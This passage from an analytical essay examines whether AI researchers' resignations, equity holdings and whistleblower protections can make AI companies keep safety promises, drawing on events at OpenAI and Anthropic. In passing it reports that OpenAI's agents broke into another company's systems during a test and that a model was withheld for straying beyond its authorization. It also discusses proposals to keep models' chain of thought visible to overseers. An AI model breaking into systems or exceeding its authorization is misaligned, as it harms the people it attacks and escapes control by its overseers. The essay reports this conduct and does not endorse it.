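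A modest cost could easily go unnoticed in figures this large. If each of the 14 departures had cost OpenAI $15 million, as in the previous section's invented example, the total would have been $210 million, or less than 1% of its revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI might also have grown faster if these researchers had stayed. The growth figures therefore don't rule out a cost, but they make it unlikely that losing the researchers cost enough to worry an executive with billions of dollars at stake.

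### Did a rival benefit?

Leike became a co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and Schulman also joined Anthropic but left the following February. For a developer, losing a researcher to a competitor is worse than losing one to a university, because the competitor gains the researcher's skills and some of their knowledge.

In the same invented example, a company gains $500 million by breaking its promise. Losing 14 researchers costs it $210 million, and the damage to future hiring costs another $100 million, so it still gains $190 million overall. If two of the 14 join a rival, and each move costs the company a further $100 million, the total cost rises to $510 million, so breaking the promise would lose the company $10 million.

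But this assumes that both of them left because of the broken promise. If one would have left anyway, as Schulman's explanation suggests, breaking the promise costs the company only $395 million. Schulman said that safety wasn't his reason for leaving, yet his skills were probably worth at least as much to a competitor as Leike's, because he had helped to create ChatGPT.

ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, which put it ahead of OpenAI. This growth is unlikely to owe much to two alignment researchers, particularly as one of them stayed at Anthropic for only half a year.

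Alignment work can have commercial value. Goldman notes that research on controlling future AI has produced some of the most effective ways to stop today's chatbots from misbehaving. But companies often publish this kind of research, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted to share its own results and help make other companies' models safer. When Leike publishes a useful method at Anthropic, OpenAI can use it without paying him. A company therefore loses less when an alignment researcher leaves than when it loses someone whose discoveries a rival would keep secret.

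Safety staff have also joined OpenAI since the resignations. It hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. If the resignations had badly damaged OpenAI's reputation among safety researchers, it would have struggled to recruit one from the competitor most associated with safety.

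### Failure, deterrent or relief

The simplest interpretation is that the threat of losing staff failed. OpenAI dissolved the team the week its leaders left, and didn't bring it back even though about a dozen other safety staff left before or after them. The researchers evidently knew about the shortfall and cared enough to leave, so the threat failed because the company didn't lose enough when they left, as few of them were essential to its next product.

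A more hopeful view is that the resignations came too late to save this promise but made later ones harder to break. They did attract political attention. In August 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) published a letter that quoted Leike's criticism and asked Altman whether Congress needed to step in to protect whistleblowers. If the resignations made OpenAI more careful, they did so mainly by alarming outsiders, not because the company needed the researchers' labor.

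OpenAI's later record gives this view only modest support. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. That was a costly decision in favor of safety. But two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. This gave OpenAI an obvious reason for caution that was unrelated to the events of 2024.

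OpenAI was also still falling short of its promises. Altman pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they didn't provide the access Altman had promised.

OpenAI may also have been glad to see these people go. According to Tech Brew, Altman admitted in the New Yorker's investigation that he felt out of tune with much of traditional AI safety. If managers saw the researchers as an obstacle, each resignation reduced internal opposition, and the replacement cost in the previous section's model would be negative. A threat to resign would then give the company another reason to break its promise.

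The dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 fits this view to some extent. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. But the researchers' account suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to drive out safety staff between the 2024 resignations and these dismissals. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until they were dismissed. Wang, a 2019 OpenAI intern, chose to return in 2025, after all the departures in the table. OpenAI had also offered members of both dissolved teams a chance to stay. It may have wanted safety researchers who would test its current models and been less interested in those who worked on superintelligence.

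The evidence best supports the interpretation that the resignations failed to make OpenAI keep its computing pledge. Most of the facts that would show whether OpenAI also learned to fear resignations, or welcomed them, remain inside the company. Its records might show whether it made Leike a serious counteroffer and whether it tried as hard to keep him as it would have tried to keep a leading capabilities researcher. If it made no effort and left the posts of departing safety researchers empty, it probably didn't want those researchers back.

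Recruitment data would help test whether the resignations did OpenAI lasting harm. If more safety researchers turned the company down after May 2024, or it had to raise their pay faster than other researchers', breaking the promise did some damage. Minutes in which executives discussed the 2024 departures before deciding to keep a later promise would be better evidence. Musk's lawsuit made some internal documents public, including Sutskever's memo. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the case concerned whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show what happened to the computing power.

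OpenAI could settle this question by publishing how much computing power the Superalignment team received each quarter and how much the same research received after the team closed. If the amount rose after May 2024, the resignations achieved more than they appear to have.

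## How does equity affect a researcher's willingness to leave?

Far more of OpenAI's researchers stayed in 2024 than left, and anyone who considered leaving had to weigh her shares as well as her principles. A researcher forfeits her unvested shares when she leaves, which gives her a reason to stay. She keeps her vested shares, but she still loses money if her protest harms the company. If she can sell them, the cash may let her live without the job.

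### What leaving costs

Suppose a researcher joins a company with a $4 million grant of shares that vests evenly over four years. After one year, she owns a quarter of them. The rest were worth $3 million when she joined, but if the company's value has tripled since then, they are worth $9 million, and she forfeits all of it by leaving. In terms of the earlier model, the rise in value may not change her moral loss from a broken promise (M), but it triples her unvested equity (E).

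A rival could offer her $9 million of its own shares to make up for the loss. But she would probably have to start a new vesting schedule, and she would have to believe that the rival's shares will do as well as her employer's. Her employer can also give her a new grant each year, so that she would always forfeit some unvested shares by leaving.

The example is modest by Anthropic's standards. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests. If half is still unvested, she would give up about $33 million by leaving.

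According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. That leaves $46 billion unvested, or about $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 or so employees. Individual amounts vary widely, since the chief financial officer alone received 14 million options in 2024. The average also excludes restricted stock units.

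Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees have equity worth more than $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have that much in vested equity. If both are roughly right, more than 2,000 employees would have to stay longer to vest that much. But the firms used different models and share prices, and Reuters couldn't verify either estimate.

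Hill's chief executive told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, because they knew what leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. This is one person's interpretation, but it is at least as plausible as the view that staff stay because they believe in Anthropic's mission.

### Why companies give shares to everyone

Shares do little to make an ordinary employee work harder, because someone who owns 0.01% of a company and adds $1 million to its value gains $100. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) compared three reasons for granting options, which were to motivate employees, to attract suitable people (sorting), and to stop people from leaving (retention). Using data on grants to middle managers, it rejected the incentive explanation and found that the data fitted sorting and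 retention. In a 2001 draft, Oyer and Schaefer calculated that in any firm with about ten or more workers, options had trivial incentive effects on employees below the top executives.

Unvested shares help retain researchers partly because share prices tend to rise when rivals are offering more. In an AI boom, a researcher gets better outside offers (O), but her unvested shares (E) also gain value, so her employer doesn't have to renegotiate her pay. If her company grows much faster than its rivals, E will rise by more than O. Anthropic's private valuation rose from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

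Sorting is more of a problem for a company with a safety mission, because shares appeal most to people who expect the company to make a lot of money. Anthropic seems to be aware of this. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they wouldn't be happy about it, but most applicants can probably guess that this is the wrong answer.

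A researcher can leave without losing her vested shares, but owning them can still discourage her from protesting. Suppose she has $10 million in vested shares, and breaking a safety promise would raise the company's value by 1%. She would gain $100,000, which probably isn't enough to change her mind about the promise. But if she and her colleagues walk out and the shares fall by 20%, she loses $2 million. She would do better financially by leaving quietly, which also puts the least pressure on the company.

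### The threat to quit in November 2023

Shares gave staff a reason to make the largest threat to resign in the industry's history. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all of them.

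Altman returned in less than a week. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office.

At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees were waiting to sell their shares in it. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, so an obvious explanation for the letter is that employees wanted the sale to go ahead.

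The sale probably isn't the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff that year. If the sale was open only to people who had held their shares for two years, as the one in October 2025 was, about half the staff couldn't have taken part, yet more than 90% signed. The newcomers had a financial motive too, because their unvested shares would be worth much less if OpenAI fell apart, but that motive wasn't immediate cash.

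Loyalty probably mattered as well. Altman had led the company through the success of ChatGPT, and the board gave staff little explanation for firing him. The letter accused the directors of lacking competence, judgment and care for the company's mission.

Fear that the company would collapse may have been the strongest motive by the end. Altman and Greg Brockman were apparently going to Microsoft and hundreds of colleagues were ready to follow, so anyone who stayed might have been left with worthless shares in an empty company. Each new signature made staying look worse and gave others more reason to sign, which is the reverse of the free-rider problem.

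These explanations are hard to separate because employees would have wanted Altman to return under any of them. Comparing employees who could sell shares with those who couldn't might have helped, but almost everyone signed, so there would be little difference between the groups.

The earlier condition for leaving, M > P + E − O, helps explain why the threat worked. Microsoft's offer raised O, and the risk of collapse lowered the pay (P) and equity (E) that staff could expect from staying, so they didn't need a large moral loss (M) to make leaving worthwhile. Staff also said in the letter only that they might resign, so signing it didn't commit them to leaving.

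By contrast, a broken safety promise would usually leave the company's shares steady or higher, with no competitor offering jobs to the entire staff. The November 2023 threat also did not obviously serve safety, since staff used it to overrule the nonprofit's board.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested shares whatever they do next. But in May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they didn't sign a release. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and another term barred them from revealing that the agreement existed.

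The researcher in the first example had $3 million in vested shares and $9 million unvested. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, leaving would cost her $9 million if she promised never to criticize the company and $12 million if she refused. Staying free to say why she left would therefore cost her the $3 million in vested shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. The New York Times put that equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

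This is unusually good evidence of how much one researcher valued his principles, because he chose before he knew that OpenAI would back down. But it shows how much he valued being able to speak after leaving, not how much he would give up to leave. We also learn little about his colleagues, because those who signed couldn't explain their reasons in public.

OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of Vox's first report. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI wrote to former employees releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, so Kokotajlo no longer had to choose between his shares and his freedom to speak.

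In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, they alleged that OpenAI's employment agreements had broken federal law, partly by making staff waive payments that Congress intended to reward reports of wrongdoing. OpenAI told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees and had sent a follow-up notice that month.

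The company gave way much faster on the exit terms than on the computing power it had promised to the Superalignment team. Bad publicity was probably one reason. Another may be that the terms threatened everyone's pay. Even a capabilities researcher with no interest in safety wouldn't want her employer to be able to cancel shares she had already earned, so the number of people who might leave over the terms (N) was potentially most of the company.

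OpenAI still had some power over former employees because it decided who could sell shares in its tender offers. In June 2024, after CNBC reported on former employees' concerns, OpenAI said that former employees could sell on the same terms as current staff.

### Vesting and share sales since 2025

OpenAI has since made it cheaper for new recruits to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had abolished its vesting cliff for new employees, after shortening it from 12 months to six that April. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change.

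Suppose a researcher with the $4 million grant discovers a broken promise and resigns after 11 months, before the share price has changed. With a one-year cliff, she keeps none of the grant. If her shares vest monthly from the start, she keeps about $917,000. The change would help someone who quickly realized she had joined the wrong company, but she would still forfeit the other $3.1 million. OpenAI seems to have made the change to attract recruits, who might otherwise worry about losing their jobs before any of their shares vested.

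Share sales have also given longer-serving staff more cash, though companies have usually limited who can sell and how much. In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. That sale valued the company at $61.5 billion. A larger sale in April 2026 paid current and former employees and other selected shareholders about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports.

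Anthropic listed its shares seven months later at $83 each. Stock that an employee sold for $1 million in April would have been worth $3.2 million at the listing price. OpenAI's valuation also rose, reaching about $500 billion in the October 2025 sale, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. That was nearly six times the valuation in the sale that was pending when the board fired Altman. Employees who have seen these gains may be reluctant to give up unvested shares, even if they already have plenty of money.

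### What the stock-market listings change

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 17% above the listing price. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's listing had slipped toward 2027. OpenAI's staff therefore still depend on share sales that the company arranges.

Anthropic's lock-up is unusually generous to ordinary staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule from the prospectus, and the table gives the main dates.

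| Who | When they can sell |
|---|---|
| Current and former employees, except founders | Up to 10% from the first trading day |
| | Up to another 35% after the annual results for 2026 |
| | More in stages during 2027 |
| Co-founders | Up to 29% after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier |
| | The rest after the results for the third quarter of 2027 or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier |

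An employee with $10 million in vested shares could therefore sell $1 million on the first day and another $3.5 million in early 2027, before tax.

After these first two opportunities, most employees will have to use a preset trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They must agree in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. The law requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 for many employees.

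A lock-up affects a researcher's decision differently from vesting. Anthropic's lock-up applies to former employees too, so she doesn't lose her shares by leaving, and she can't sell them any sooner by staying. But it keeps her wealth tied to the share price for longer. If she resigns and publicly accuses the company of breaking a promise, any fall in the price will reduce the value of shares she can't yet sell.

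The share price may also fall for other reasons. Anthropic's shares dropped by as much as 10% before the market opened on their second day of trading, amid fears that insiders would sell, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. A long slump would make unvested shares less valuable, so researchers would give up less by leaving. The companies would then have to offer new grants or more cash to keep them.

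### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This might make them more willing to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, since most of the loss would fall on charities. But IBTimes UK notes that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so even those who fulfill their pledges will have more than $4 billion left.

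Staff can also give shares away, and Anthropic adds to what they give. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic will contribute three times as much. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic will match it one for one.

Matched giving can make resigning more costly for employees who plan to donate their shares. Suppose an early employee has $9 million in unvested shares and plans to donate half of them when they vest. If the three-to-one match applies, her $4.5 million donation becomes $18 million for charity. By resigning, she gives up $4.5 million for herself and $18 million for causes she cares about, perhaps including AI safety research. She could reasonably decide that staying for another year does more good than resigning in a protest that would probably fail.

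### Does wealth make researchers freer to leave?

The best argument that equity doesn't trap researchers is that it has made many of them rich. Someone with $20 million in the bank probably cares less about the next $9 million than someone with nothing would.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra money matters less to a researcher as she gets richer. Economists commonly assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Under that assumption, and ignoring her salary, other savings and outside offers, her financial incentive to stay depends on how many times richer she would become by staying until all her shares vest. The table uses the same $4 million grant.

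| Situation | Wealth if she leaves now | Wealth if she stays | How many times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year vested, company value tripled | $3 million | $12 million | 4 |
| One year vested, company value up 30 times | $30 million | $120 million | 4 |
| Three years vested, company value tripled | $9 million | $12 million | 1.3 |
| The same, with a new $12 million grant | $9 million | $24 million | 2.7 |

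On this assumption, a rising share price doesn't make her freer to leave, because it multiplies what she already owns and what she would forfeit by the same factor. She becomes freer as her shares vest, though a new grant can undo much of that. But if she has little use for more than $10 million, she can afford to give up the other $90 million in the second row.

Anthropic's figures suggest that its option holders, as a group, are becoming freer to leave. About 51% of their paper gains had vested by the end of June 2026 and about 61% by the end of September. But these figures include former employees and exclude restricted stock units. They also combine early recruits with recent ones, who have vested a much smaller share. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. On an ordinary four-year schedule,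 even the first of these recruits would have vested less than half of their first grant.

There is little direct evidence on whether money leads researchers to quit over safety. Studies of lottery winners give a rough idea of how sudden wealth affects work in general. In 2017, the economist David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. Most people evidently don't stop working when they come into money, but the winners weren't deciding whether to stay at a company they considered dangerous.

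The few cases at AI developers don't support a simple rule about how equity affects willingness to leave. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of what he had, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before its listing without waiting for his equity to vest, so researchers don't have to be wealthy to leave. The October 2025 share sale made many OpenAI employees rich, but no mass resignation over safety followed.

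Wealth and concern about safety also tend to go together. Weinberg reports that many of Anthropic's early employees, who have gained the most from its growth, are increasingly alarmed about what advanced AI could do. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If these people start to resign now that they can sell shares, it will be difficult to tell whether they left because they could afford to or because they had become more worried.

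The first useful test will probably come after Anthropic publishes its annual results in early 2027, when staff can sell another 35% of their holdings. If wealth frees people to act on their principles, resignations over safety should rise in the following months, mainly among early employees whose shares have vested. A rise in resignations of every kind would be much weaker evidence, because people who can afford to retire or start their own companies may leave whether or not Anthropic keeps its promises.

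## Can researchers detect a broken promise and report it?

A researcher who is able to resign over a broken promise still has to find out that the company broke it, which requires knowing exactly what the company promised and what it did. If she wants colleagues to resign with her, she also needs to know that they have found out.

### What a researcher has to know

The members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew they were short of computing power. To prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, they would also have needed to know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and how much of their share was due each year.

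Test results are even harder for most staff to check. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives "meaningful" help to someone making a biological weapon. The testing team sees the results, but most capabilities researchers don't unless somebody shows them, and those who do see them may disagree about whether the help is meaningful. If there is a 50% chance that the results spread beyond the testing team, and a 60% chance that staff who see them recognize a breach, the chance of detection (d in the earlier model) is 30%. In the original example, the company would then keep its promise only if at least 105 researchers were ready to leave, compared with 35 when d was 80%.

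That model also assumes that either all the staff find out or none do. Suppose 50 researchers would leave if they knew about a breach, but only the 12 on a restricted project know. Losing those 12 would cost the company $180 million, far less than the $500 million it gains from the breach, and job candidates who never hear of the breach can't hold it against the company. The 12 could tell the other 38, but they might lose their jobs for sharing confidential information.

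Companies have good commercial reasons to restrict access, particularly to a model's architecture, or internal design. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a deal that Anthropic announced in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic offered METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems but told its own employees not to share information about architectures, because of the risk of leaks. This information can also matter for safety, because some architectures make it harder to see how a model reasons.

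Even when staff notice a problem, they may not be able to get the company to fix it. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives defended the pace of testing, saying that the company had release dates to meet. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress in August 2026, it didn't mention the warnings.

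### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for more freedom to speak about risks. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

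The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employer.

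Whistleblower law didn't solve the problem, they said, because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. In 2024, a researcher who saw her employer skip a promised safety test probably had no crime to report, unlike an engineer who sees her employer dumping toxic waste.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with someone's vested equity.
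2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

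The fourth principle is the most demanding, since it would sometimes protect people who publish a company's secrets. The signatories limited it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. But they didn't say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed, and a company and a frustrated employee would often disagree about that.

In response, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff, but it didn't commit to the four principles. Google declined to comment. Anthropic partly met the principles that October, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive responsible for the policy, and said it wouldn't use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments meet most of the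 first principle but fall short of the second, because the reports go to the company and not to a regulator or an independent body.

### What the law protects

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff, relying on a law that protects investors. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to it. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements made staff waive rewards for such reports and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements may have been illegal even if OpenAI was doing nothing dangerous.

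A broken safety promise is a matter for the SEC only if it misled investors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. A developer that told investors it always ran certain safety tests, and then skipped them, might face similar charges. Anthropic's stock-market listing also gives its staff more protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

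California's Senate Bill 53 has given AI developers' staff specific whistleblower protections since 1 January 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with a contract under California law is protected when reporting a violation of the bill's requirements. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee, and a capabilities researcher who notices a danger may not. Legislators dropped contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

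Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

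Covered employees also have to report their concerns to specific people or authorities. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists the Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups such as METR aren't on the list.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director whom the employee accuses doesn't receive the summary. The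 monthly updates should help with detection, because an employee who has only a suspicion can find out what the company discovered. But if only 12 people know about a project, managers will quickly guess who complained.

The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and give them six years to bring a claim. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the Hugging Face attack.

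The bill hasn't passed. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

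Congress might also replace California's rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that under a pending House package, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". The effect on researchers would depend on which whistleblower protections the final version kept.

A 2019 European Union directive protects people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report. But it probably gives little protection to a researcher who works in San Francisco.

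The table applies these rules to four examples. A court could disagree with some of the answers.

| What the company does | Would California protect someone who reports it? | Would the EU? | Would the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a test that its current safety framework requires | Yes, if it is a large developer | If the AI Act also requires the test | Only if this creates a substantial and specific danger |
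| Ignores evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, for covered employees | Probably | Yes |
| Gives its safety team less computing power than it promised | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Weakens its safety framework and publishes the change properly | No | Probably not | Probably not |

California protects staff who report the skipped test because its law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. That requirement doesn't cover a promise that a company makes in a blog post but leaves out of its framework. Staff therefore have the least protection for reporting that a company has denied its safety team resources or quietly lowered the standard, which are two of the most contentious kinds of broken promise.

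### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written a 2025 paper arguing that AI developers should preserve their models' chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, because it helps people see how AI systems make decisions. OpenAI's reasoning models have written out these steps since late 2024. Korbak and Balesni led the paper before they joined OpenAI.

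In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni then helped write a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt, he shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

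Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help with it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had complained inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access.

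On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

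They each say OpenAI gave them a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, and he denies leaking.

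Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

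The researchers believe they were really fired for their work on safety. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI punished them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

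On 9 October, OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

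The available evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers have given specific accounts that outsiders could check against OpenAI's records, while OpenAI has made only general accusations. But an employer may have legal and security reasons not to publish its evidence, and disappearing messages make a leak harder to investigate. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators.

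OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says that part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

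California's law might not help the researchers even if their account is true. Telling a board member or an executive about a catastrophic risk could count as a protected report, but Balesni's worry about future designs may have been too general to qualify. Conversations with METR and Greenblatt wouldn't count. The researchers would also have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

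### An earlier leak inquiry

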